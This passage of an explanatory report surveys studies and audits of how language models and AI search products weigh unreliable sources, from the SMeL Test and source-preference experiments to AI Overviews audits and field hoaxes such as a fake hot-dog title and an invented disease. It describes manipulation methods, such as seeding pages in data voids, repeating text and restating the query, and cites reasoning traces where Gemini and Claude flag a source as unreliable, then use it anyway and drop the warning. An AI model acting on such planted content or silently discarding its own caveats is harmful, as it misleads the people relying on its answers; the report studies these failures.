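For the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test), Ahdritz and Kleiman used 600 invented subjects: 200 government agencies, 200 crimes and 200 natural disasters. They set a figure for each one, such as an agency's budget or the number of people who witnessed a crime. GPT-4o then wrote documents containing that figure, imitating the style of seven sources. These were, roughly from most to least trustworthy, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the fan-fiction site fanfiction.net, and "Unknown", a rambling, conspiratorial text with no author. Each document came with the web address of its supposed source and appeared among unrelated web pages.

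The test includes three tasks. In one, the model gets a single relevant document, whose source is 4chan, fan fiction or "Unknown", and is asked for the figure in it. It should answer "I don't know". In another, the model gets a reliable document and an unreliable one with slightly different figures, and should answer with the reliable one's figure. For example, a Britannica-style article gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a short story gives it as $9.5 billion. In the summary task, the model gets two documents with different facts about the same subject and should leave out those from the unreliable one. Every prompt told the model to evaluate the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

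The table shows how often five models failed, in per cent. Each range covers the results for 4chan, fan fiction and "Unknown", which appeared in all three tasks.

| Model | Only the unreliable page | A reliable page disagrees | Summary of both pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | 10–28 | 20–46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 83–100 | 7–28 | 32–85 |
| o4-mini | 96–100 | 1–7 | 24–42 |
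| o3 | 99–100 | 1–28 | 41–56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71 | 3–16 | 5–25 |

When given only an unreliable source, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 repeated its figure almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37% of the time for 4chan and 71% for fan fiction. Errors fell sharply when the models also had a reliable document that contradicted it. o3 was wrong between 1% and 8% of the time in 11 of its 12 source pairings, including those with Reddit. The exception was Wikipedia against "Unknown", at 27.7%. That pairing doesn't look especially hard, and o4-mini was wrong on it only 3.2% of the time.

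The results for a single bad page depend partly on the prompt, which asked for "nothing but the answer". A model therefore could not add that the figure came from a short story, as a search product could. The prompt also told models to discard "less trustworthy" sources, which is slightly odd when only one page is relevant. But Gemini abstained in 29% to 63% of cases with the same prompt, so the instruction was clear enough for a model to follow.

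A second page may help so much because it lets the model compare sources. A model can choose between an encyclopaedia and a short story just by ranking them, but to decline to answer when it has only the short story, it needs a minimum standard that the story fails to meet. Models that rank sources well but have no such standard would produce roughly this pattern of errors.

Whether a search also returns a reliable page matters a good deal, because in a data void there may not be one. When a reliable page contradicts the unreliable one, o3's usual error rate is about 3%. When there is only the unreliable page, it is about 99%. Suppose 100 searches return an unreliable page, and 90 of them also return a reliable page that disagrees. At those rates, o3 would get about 3 of those 90 wrong, and nearly all of the other 10.

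Failure rates rose again in the summary task. With Reddit included, o3's ranged from 41% to 87%, but every figure above 60% was for Reddit. Ahdritz and Kleiman class forums as potentially trustworthy, and in this task the fact from Reddit didn't contradict the other document, so including it in a summary was not clearly wrong. Including a detail from fan fiction in a factual summary is much harder to defend, and o3 did that about half the time.

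Reasoning models did much better when sources gave conflicting figures. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that this holds across all three tasks, but o3 did worse than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, in all nine summary pairings that left out Reddit. This may be because o3's summaries included more detail of every kind. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3 did only about as well as the 4-billion-parameter version on most pairings of conflicting sources. The order of the documents also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the reliable document came first, while GPT-4o was often more accurate when the reliable document came last.

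Machine-written documents may not closely resemble real ones, so Ahdritz and Kleiman ran a second version with news articles. They paired 413 Reuters stories with articles on the same subjects from sites that the fact-checker PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They then inserted a trivial invented detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, into both articles in each pair, with a different value in each. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the machine-written documents to 28.8%, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. The rates may have risen because two news articles differ less in style than the New York Times and 4chan do.

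However, most of Gemini's errors on the news articles were abstentions. It answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, which the test counts as wrong. In one case, it explained that one article described Colin Powell in a yellow shirt and the other in a pink one, and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it still did not give Reuters' colour. Gemini sometimes abstained even when it had a good source, yet it usually answered from fan fiction when it had nothing else. Making a model more cautious overall would stop it answering from fan fiction but would also make it abstain more often when it has a good source.

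### Familiar facts and newer models

The SMeL Test used only invented subjects, but many real searches concern things a model already knows, and that knowledge should give it some protection against unreliable sources.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested that protection with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other chatbots agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The drop was smaller in a milder test with one misleading message. Accuracy fell by 17.6% on questions where the model also knew the surrounding facts well, and by 28.8% where it knew them poorly. Similarly, a person who knows a mathematician's whole career is harder to mislead about one post he held.

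The published SMeL scores cover only models released by April 2025, and companies have since replaced all of them. The nearest equivalent for a 2026 model is *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), a small study of Claude Opus 5. Bronder asked the model for the colour code of an invented item, gave it a single record as evidence, which was sometimes false, and allowed it to abstain. Opus 5 repeated the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the record looked like the result of a database lookup, and in 15 of 24 when the record also carried the label "unchecked" and two caution notices.

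That comparison is probably too harsh in making the warnings look useless, because it leaves out the trials with correct records. Opus 5 couldn't tell false records from correct ones, so both belong in the count. Across both kinds, it used 25 of 36 records without a warning and 18 of 36 with one. The warnings may have had some effect, but the samples are too small to establish it.

The results also varied a lot with the set-up. When Bronder reran the test of plain records four days later, the model repeated the false code in only 7 of 24 trials. In a different set-up, where the prompt mentioned the records in advance and included an instruction to inspect them, the model repeated the code in 117 of 120 trials. None of these rates is comparable with o3's 99%, because nothing about a plain record suggests fiction or a joke.

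The most encouraging result came when Opus 5 could check the code with a reliable tool. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. This check was unusually easy, since the tool was always right and the prompt invited the model to use it. A search product can often look for a second source too, but in a data void there may be none.

### Which kinds of source models favour

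The SMeL Test uses sites that models know from training, so its results reflect both how a model treats newspapers in general and what it has learned about the New York Times in particular. *Whose Facts Win?* separates these effects by inventing the sources as well as the facts. The researchers started with 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 conflicting pairs. They presented each version of the facts in a plain table, so writing style could not influence the model's choice.

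In one example, two tables describe a woman named Sarah Kim. They agree on her job, height and hair colour but give different dates of birth, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987. A table's source could be a government office such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a made-up newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The model had to pick one of the two dates.

A model may favour a date for reasons that have nothing to do with its source, such as its position in the prompt. To remove these effects, the researchers asked each question with and without source names, and defined the preference for a source as

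preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when the registry supports 1986 and a social media user supports 1987, the model's preference for the registry is 18 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over all the pairs and showed every pair in both orders.

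The experiment covered 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, with little difference between private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

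All the models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". They also favoured more popular sources, as measured by newspaper circulation or number of followers. Popularity is a questionable guide to reliability, and a preference for popular sources would not lead a model to discount The Onion. Giving a source an academic title, or using a newspaper local to the subject, made only a slight difference.

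A model's ranking of sources can be consistent but have little effect on its choice between two named sources. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, favored a government source over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4.

The researchers also added the option "Can't be answered". Two conflicting tables without sources give no basis for choosing between them, yet most models gave this option a low probability (0.2% for OLMo-2 32B, 20.0% for Gemma 3 27B). Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59.4%. This fits the idea that models rank sources but have no minimum standard, although they may have treated the question as a test in which one answer had to be right.

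The models in *Whose Facts Win?* chose a letter without reasoning first, and none was among the most capable at the time of testing. Web pages are also less tidy than tables, and their claims are rarely equally plausible. The paper is therefore better evidence of which sources models prefer than of how often a search product would choose the worse page.

Models can respond strongly to a source's reliability when the prompt states it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions where a source suggested a wrong answer and the prompt described that source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The study's measure of how often models adopted the wrong answer rose from 1.3% with the least reliable source to 58.6% with the most reliable for Gemma, from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude, and only from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT. The high figures are not clearly mistakes,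 because it is often sensible to follow a source that is right 90% of the time. But web pages don't come with accuracy rates, so a search-based system has to estimate how reliable they are.

### A weak source that appears twice

The ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* turned out to be easy to reverse. The researchers took the strongest kind of source, government, and the weakest, social media users, and gave the social media side more support in three ways:

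| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it | Which source models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating one user's table reversed the preference for the government source in all 13 models, whereas naming two users above a single table had little effect. The models apparently responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people supported it, even though a second person's agreement can be evidence and might justify trusting two users over one office. In Gemma 3 4B, repetition moved the answer by 33.2 points, about ten times the 3.4 points by which a government source had outweighed a social media user.

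Repetition also swayed most models when the repeated information had no named source. All the models preferred a table from a named source to an unattributed table when each appeared once, but most preferred the unattributed table when it alone appeared twice.

The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved answers back towards the stronger source, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. A training method they devised worked better.

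Search engines can remove exact duplicates before a model reads them, so identical tables may exaggerate the problem. Reworded copies are harder to catch and may be more persuasive. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six older models with false statements that contradicted their own answers. The models were much more likely to accept a false statement when they were given several paraphrases of it than when the same sentence was repeated word for word. Paraphrasing also worked better than adding supporting details. The automated sites in Lily Ray's account of the false Google update may have produced reworded copies like these.

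In that study, GPT-4 kept its own answer to almost half of a set of questions about well-known subjects. All six models were more likely to keep an answer if they had given it consistently when the researchers reworded the question. Repetition is therefore likely to be most effective in data voids.

### Pages with no name attached

Without a source's name, a model has to judge a page by its text. In 2024, Wan and colleagues tested what makes text persuasive to models, including GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2. All the models tested are now several generations old. They saw no web addresses, so they could not rank the sites even if they knew them well.

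The researchers collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and found real web passages on both sides. They gave a model one passage that supported yes and one that supported no, and told it to answer using only that text. They paired every passage with at least five opposing ones. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. For example, if a passage was shown with each of eight opposing passages in both orders, and the model's answer agreed with it in 12 of those 16 trials, its win rate was 75%.

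For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor of a high win rate was how closely the passage's meaning matched the question, as measured by a program like those search systems use to select passages. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary did not predict the win rate.

Correlations like these could have other causes, so Wan and colleagues also edited the passages and measured how their persuasiveness changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or made the passage less persuasive. Starting the passage with a sentence that said the text was about the question, and then repeating the question, raised the win rate substantially.

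That added sentence contains no evidence, so it should not have helped. Website owners can easily write something like it, and many already put likely search questions in their headings. The headline on ResFrac's page had the same advantage by accident, which would have helped the page both in retrieval and when the model compared it with other pages.

The result for references is less damning than it sounds, because Claude Instant wrote the edits. The added references were probably weak evidence, and a careful human reader might have ignored them too. A neutral tone is also weak evidence, since anyone can write a false claim neutrally. But the models did not evaluate these features more carefully, for example by checking whether a reference supported the claim. They relied mostly on relevance, which does not rule out jokes.

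The models in this study never saw who published a page, so the results don't show that models ignore the publisher. The preferences in *Whose Facts Win?* suggest that a name would have had some effect. Together, the two studies support keeping the source's name attached to each passage. But the SMeL Test, which gave an address for every document, shows that the name alone is often not enough.

### Rating a source and acting on the rating

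All the models in the SMeL Test could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them to in a separate question, so the models' failures did not come from mistaking fan fiction for reference material. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) shows how a model can recognise a bad source and still use it.

Gemini had to summarise an invented government agency using a Wikipedia-style article and a piece of fan fiction. At the planning stage, it wrote that "fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source" and that it should use the story only if another document supported it. No other document did, but its first draft mentioned grants for local resilience projects, which appeared only in the story. In the final summary, it also used a name from the story, writing that the agency may run grant programs "such as a Climate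 Resilience Grant Program".

Only the word "may" remains of the warning in the summary. A reader would take it as mild uncertainty about the agency's activities and would not know that the program came from a story. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common failure in Gemini, which identifies the unreliable source early but drops its own warning as the trace goes on. A trace is not always an accurate record of how a model reaches its answer, but this one contains both the warning and the borrowed name.

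*Whose Facts Win?* measured the same gap across many cases. The researchers asked the 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any facts to choose between, and compared the replies with the models' earlier choices. Each model made 15 comparisons, for a total of 195 results. In 139, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but more strongly. In 38, or about one in five, the model had clearly favored one source in its choices but clearly favored the other when asked directly.

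Many of the reversals involved models whose choices had differed from the other models' choices. For instance, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B had favoured younger people over older ones as sources, and both stated the opposite preference when asked. The models' stated preferences agreed with one another more closely than their choices did. A company that tested a model by asking it to rate websites would therefore probably get a reassuring, fairly standard list, and would learn less than it hoped about the answers the model would write.

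Ratings of individual passages were even less informative in Wan and colleagues' study. The researchers asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing a passage was, and the scores had little relation to how often the same passage won. Those were older models, though, and rating how convincing a text is may be harder than saying that an encyclopaedia is more reliable than a forum.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the gap begins in training. Models learn from a huge mix of documents, mostly without source labels, and rarely see several documents on the same subject side by side. They can learn from text about the media that encyclopaedias are reliable, yet get little practice at giving an encyclopaedia's figure more weight than a story's. This explanation is plausible, but the SMeL Test does not test it.

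Newer models still show a version of the gap. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4 and two open models with sources that reported impossible statistics. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. In some threads, the source that disagreed with the rest supported its figure with a 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true value probably lies, that was only 0.06 percentage points wide. With a sample of 2,400 customers and a rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

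When the researchers showed the models that claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. In the thread, the flaw hardly affected their estimates. The researchers measured the dissenting source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched the dissenting one. Across three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the dissenting source's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. The difference was somewhat larger for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.48 with impossible statistics and 0.58 with valid ones.

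Some reasoning traces resemble Gemini's treatment of the fan fiction. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious and "unrealistically precise", but still decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight. The analyst put customer retention at 49%, the other sources put it at about 82%, and Sonnet estimated 52% to 55%. Sonnet questioned the statistic in 29% of its traces on the customer-retention threads, but it still endorsed the source in about half of those. Opus questioned it in 15% of its traces and endorsed the source in 65% of those.

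The models' credibility ratings also went wrong once other sources were present. When Pradhan and Goley asked for the most credible source in the thread, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the SMeL Test, models usually rated sources correctly but did not use those ratings in their answers. Better source ratings would help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

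These experiments also differ from web search in that the flaw was in the numbers and the source otherwise looked competent. Many people would miss it too, and some of the flaws were hard for the models to find. When asked to review an impossible result from a marketing test, no model identified the specific problem in more than 23% of cases.

The model's task also differed between the two halves of the experiment. It reviewed a claim in one and gave an estimate in the other, so the change of task may explain as much as the extra sources do. Search products mostly get the second kind of request. Someone who asks how to keep cheese on a pizza wants a method, and few people would think to ask for a review of the pages first.

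## Audits and field tests of search products in use

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the unreliable pages and gave them to the model. In a working product, the search engine selects the pages, and it may filter out most fan fiction and anonymous posts before the model writes an answer. Outsiders can test these products with an audit, by running many searches and grading the answers, or with a field test, by publishing a false claim to see whether products repeat it.

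### Where AI Overviews get their information

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis conducted what the university calls the broadest independent audit of AI Overviews to date. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches trending in the United States and ran them in a fresh browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. The researchers saved each overview with its links, the ordinary results on the same page, and most of the cited web pages.

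Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit used trending searches, which are popular, so it provides little evidence about the rare queries where data voids are most likely. Roughly half the searches were about sport. Only 289 were about food and drink, and 71 of those produced an overview.

The overviews contained 61,212 citations, typically eight per overview. Xu and colleagues rated them with a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary first-page results. Much of the gap comes from social media and video sites, which supplied 49.9% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the citations.

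But few people read a whole page of results, and the overviews' advantage disappears when they are compared with only the results near the top. The next table compares average scores within the same searches. The overviews' scores vary slightly between rows because each row includes only searches where both the overview and the results compared with it had a rated link.

| Ordinary results included | Overview sources | Ordinary results |
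|---|---|---|
| First result only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Someone who always opened the first link would therefore have read a slightly more credible site, on average, than the overview's sources. The result also depends on the rating used, since a score based on how news sites link to one another showed no clear difference between the two groups. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo that found overviews' sources less credible than ordinary results.

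Cited sites that were missing from the first page of results scored slightly better on average than those that also appeared there (0.757 against 0.724). Only 3.4% of the citations to sites missing from the first page were to social media or video sites. Whatever process adds these sites does not seem to bring in many forum posts, at least for popular searches.

### Why a site's rating can miss a joke

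Nearly everything a site publishes gets the same credibility score. The index has separate entries for a few parts of sites, such as Facebook's news section, but a broadcaster's comedy gets the same score as its journalism unless someone has rated the two separately. The satirical column that Perplexity used in its answer about Tesla would get Radio France's score. UPI's report on Cwmbran's roundabouts would get the score of an established news agency, although it repeated an April Fools' joke.

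An average can also hide a page that does get a low score. If seven of an overview's eight sources score 0.8 and the eighth scores 0.2, the mean is 0.725, about the same as the average for the whole audit. That mean is reassuring if the eighth page contributed a minor detail. But if the other seven are about pizza in general and only the eighth explains how to keep the cheese on, the overview's advice will probably come from the lowest-scoring page.

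The credibility ratings covered only 60.4% of the overviews' citations and 48.6% of the first-page links. Most of the unrated links led to social platforms or companies' own websites. An unrated site can be an excellent source, as the National Football League's site is for football fixtures. However, ResFrac's site, Lily Ray's blog and the SEO agencies' blogs would probably be unrated too, so the comparison of credibility leaves out many pages of the kind that caused the documented errors.

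### Why matching the page is not enough

Xu and colleagues also checked whether overviews reported their sources accurately. They had a language model split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims, though sometimes only in broader terms. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page that the researchers could read, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the sources disagreed about the remaining 1.4%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

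The 11% rate of claims without proper support is an upper limit. Weather forecasts and school closures often changed between the search and the check, so a correct overview could look wrong. The researchers also did not collect text from Reddit, YouTube or other social platforms. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Like FACTS Grounding, this check tests faithfulness, so the rock answer would have passed. The glue answer would probably not have been checked, because Xu and colleagues told the model to extract facts and leave out advice or instructions to the reader, and "add some glue" is an instruction. Even if the model had extracted it, the researchers would not have had the Reddit comment to compare it with. These choices are sensible for a study of whether citations support factual claims, but they exclude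 many of the practical questions people ask search engines.

According to Xu and colleagues, the credibility of an overview's sources has little to do with how accurately it reports them. Switching to better sites would therefore do little to reduce misreadings, and more careful reading would not stop overviews from presenting jokes as fact.

The audit also helps explain why people who see a screenshot of a bad answer often cannot reproduce it. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%.

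### Checking the answers themselves

Comparing AI overviews with known correct answers can catch errors even when an overview accurately repeats a false page. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building and checking AI models, entered the 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's closed-book test, into Google. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

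Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of their usual result on a corrected version. This answers the complaint about mistakes fairly well but not the one about realism. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. Ordinary questions are therefore probably easier. But each SimpleQA question has a single settled answer, which usually means that a sound source exists somewhere, whereas a question like how many rocks to eat has no such source.

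The Star reports that this error rate means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but that estimate is probably too high. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, assuming every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the Washington University audit, the figure falls to about 7 million. It would fall further if ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

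Oumi also found that the more accurate version's answers were harder to verify. The share of correct answers that were not fully supported by their linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. In the later round, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. The Washington University audit found 89%, but the two figures are hard to compare because Oumi checked claims against the short passages that the links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of pages, where support is easier to find. Oumi also relied on its own checking model, and the only hand-check for which it gives results covered 25 overviews.

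Among the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most cited site and Reddit the fourth. In the other audit, Facebook came third and Reddit supplied less than 1% of citations. Obscure factual questions may lead to forums more often than trending searches do, which would explain the difference and fit the idea of a data void. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%, a gap too small to blame Facebook for the errors.

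The wrong answers that The Star describes had several causes. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica opened. Its sources were a Facebook post that did not mention the opening, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. None of these sources was a joke, but the system failed to weigh poor evidence. Another overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. A third, from outside the test, was shown to a man in Toronto and stated that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. The 9% error rate therefore includes misreadings of good pages as well as trust in bad ones, and Oumi did not count them separately.

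### Before and after chatbots could search

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims that are circulating in the news. One prompt asked whether a Moldovan politician, Igor Grosu, had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep, a claim spread by a Russian influence operation. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer. Because the testers choose prompts based on false claims, the results don't show how often ordinary users receive false claims from chatbots.

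NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared ten leading products in August 2024 and August 2025. Between those dates, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them answer more prompts they would once have declined. The table also includes July 2025 results for 11 products from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

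| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

False information did nearly double between the two Augusts, as the headline said, but debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots went from avoiding many questions to answering all of them. Under CRAG's scoring rule, which penalises wrong answers, the average score falls only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. A false answer may be far worse than no answer for someone asking about a rumour during an election, in which case the second set of chatbots would be clearly worse.

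The increase is partly due to chatbots no longer declining to answer. In August 2024 they answered 69% of prompts, and 26% of those answers were false. If they had answered every prompt at the same error rate, 26% of all prompts would have received false answers instead of 18%. That accounts for about 8 of the 17 percentage points, and perhaps more if the prompts they declined were the hard ones.

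NewsGuard attributes the problem to search, arguing that chatbots now draw on a polluted web, some of it deliberately seeded with propaganda, and treat unreliable sites as credible. This is plausible because many of the claims were too new to be in the models' training data. A chatbot without search could still have accepted a false premise in the prompt, but it would have had no web page to support that premise.

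The July figures make the comparison between years much less convincing. In July 2025, a month before the August audit, most of these products presumably already had web search, yet the chatbots repeated only 20% of the false claims. As a share of the prompts they answered, that is 21%, which is lower than in August 2024 and would have suggested that answers had improved. NewsGuard chooses new claims each month, and some are harder than others. NewsGuard (2025) blamed the poor results for June on breaking news, when false claims spread before reliable reports appeared. Since the rate can change by 15 points in one month, it is hard to explain a 17-point change over a year with confidence.

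Perplexity's results also don't fit NewsGuard's explanation. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later. Gaining search cannot explain that change, because Perplexity was built around web search and could use it in both audits. The web may have become more polluted, Perplexity may have changed how it selects pages, or the later claims may have been harder. The scores for single products may also rest on few prompts. The two best results in 2025, Claude's 10% and Gemini's 16.67%, would result from 3 and 5 false answers out of 30.

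NewsGuard's audits show that chatbots with web access still repeated false claims, but they cannot show that web access caused the increase. Isolating the effect of search would require testing the same model on the same prompts on the same day, with search on and off.

### Invented claims in the wild

Field tests make it easier to trace an answer to its source, as with Lily Ray's core update and BBC journalist Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking. Google's answer listed Germain first among half a dozen technology journalists and cited his victory at a South Dakota championship that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's own data show almost no searches on the subject, so there was hardly anything else to find, and Germain had in effect created and filled a data void.

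He also made up a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, the interviewer searched for the subject during the conversation. An AI Overview described Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly directs traffic while keeping three hoops spinning. The claim was silly enough that it should have raised some doubt even without a better source.

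Katie Notopoulos, the Business Insider writer who had eaten the glue pizza, then tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the product she tested still named him as champion. He thinks the main reason was that other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, exposing the hoax made the false answer harder to displace, much as Notopoulos's own report about glue had been the source of the second glue answer. But the company may also have changed something after his article appeared, and one failed attempt isn't enough to establish the cause.

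The Star quoted Google as replying that most of these examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do." That is fair for the hot-dog example, but Germain told Scientific American that he had found the same weakness in more serious searches, including answers about a medical product that relied on a company's fake study and financial answers that drew on sponsored content. He also mentioned a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers about the best product in a category cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. Such a post may be accurate, but the company has an obvious motive for writing it, which a summary can easily omit.

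The test using bixonimania, an invented disease, is closer to a real search because people do ask about its supposed symptoms, sore and itchy eyes after too much screen time. A Swedish researcher made up the condition and put out fabricated studies of it. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several chatbots might then have suggested it to someone with those symptoms.

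da Costa, in *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among the products that repeated the invention within weeks. That is probably too soon for retraining, so the first answers most likely came from search. da Costa describes an answer that blames blue light and gives the condition a prevalence of 1 in 90,000. A figure like that makes a diagnosis sound well researched, and it would survive extraction and summary better than any warning.

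Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the project as evidence that chatbots can accept false information even when the signs are obvious. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also missed the signs and cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper for Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal that later retracted it. It also quotes a researcher named Omar, who found that models make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor had written it.

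Detecting the two inventions requires different judgements about sources. Germain's ranking praised him and appeared on his own website, so the publisher alone was a reason for doubt. The fake studies looked like preprints, which are research papers that no journal has yet reviewed. Preprint sites also host a lot of serious work, so a rating of the whole site would not have exposed the fakes. A system had to notice the clues in the text, or that no hospital, textbook or other research group had ever mentioned the disease.

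Like screenshots, field tests do not show how often products fail, partly because few journalists publish the attempts that didn't fool a product. The false pages made for these tests can also stay online and mislead people who don't know about the experiment, as the Cureus paper shows.

### Whether good ranking hides credulous models

The audits and the laboratory tests seem to disagree. In the audits, AI Overviews cite fairly credible sites on average, but in the SMeL Test, models such as o3 almost always repeated figures from a lone piece of fan fiction.

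Both results can be true if the search engine rarely passes unreliable pages to the model. Suppose one product adopts 90% of claims from unreliable pages and another adopts 20%, with the other illustrative values in the earlier error formula unchanged. If 1% of popular searches retrieve unreliable evidence, the products' error rates differ by only half a percentage point. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.4 points between two audits of 7,583 overviews each, so the two products would look much alike. In data voids, where 60% of searches might retrieve unreliable evidence, the gap would be 29 points.

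The field tests fit this explanation. When a search returned almost nothing except the invented page, ranking could not help, and several products repeated the page's claims. NewsGuard gave a similar explanation for its June results, saying that reliable reports about breaking news were scarce or late.

But the explanation has weaknesses. Google withholds overviews from most searches, and it may do so more often when the results are poor, which would also improve the audit results. The models in current products may also be less likely to rely on unreliable pages than the older ones in the SMeL Test. Claude did not repeat the hot-dog claim, and ChatGPT added a caution about Ray's update. Finally, ranking did not prevent the original glue answer, even though the search was ordinary.

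The strongest evidence would come from an audit that grouped searches by the quality of the available pages and compared how often answers in each group repeated false claims. Outsiders can only approximate this because they see just the pages a product cites, and, as Oumi acknowledges, the model may also have read pages that the product never shows. They would need the company's own records to tell whether an overview with eight respectable links came from a good set of pages or from a set that included a joke the model did not use.

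## Tests of remedies and whether fixes carry over to new cases

A company can act at any step between a question and its answer. It can withhold the overview, exclude some pages, rank them lower, train the model to weigh sources differently, or change what the answer tells the reader. Remedies applied early depend less on the model's judgement, but they tend to remove good answers along with bad ones.

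### Showing no overview

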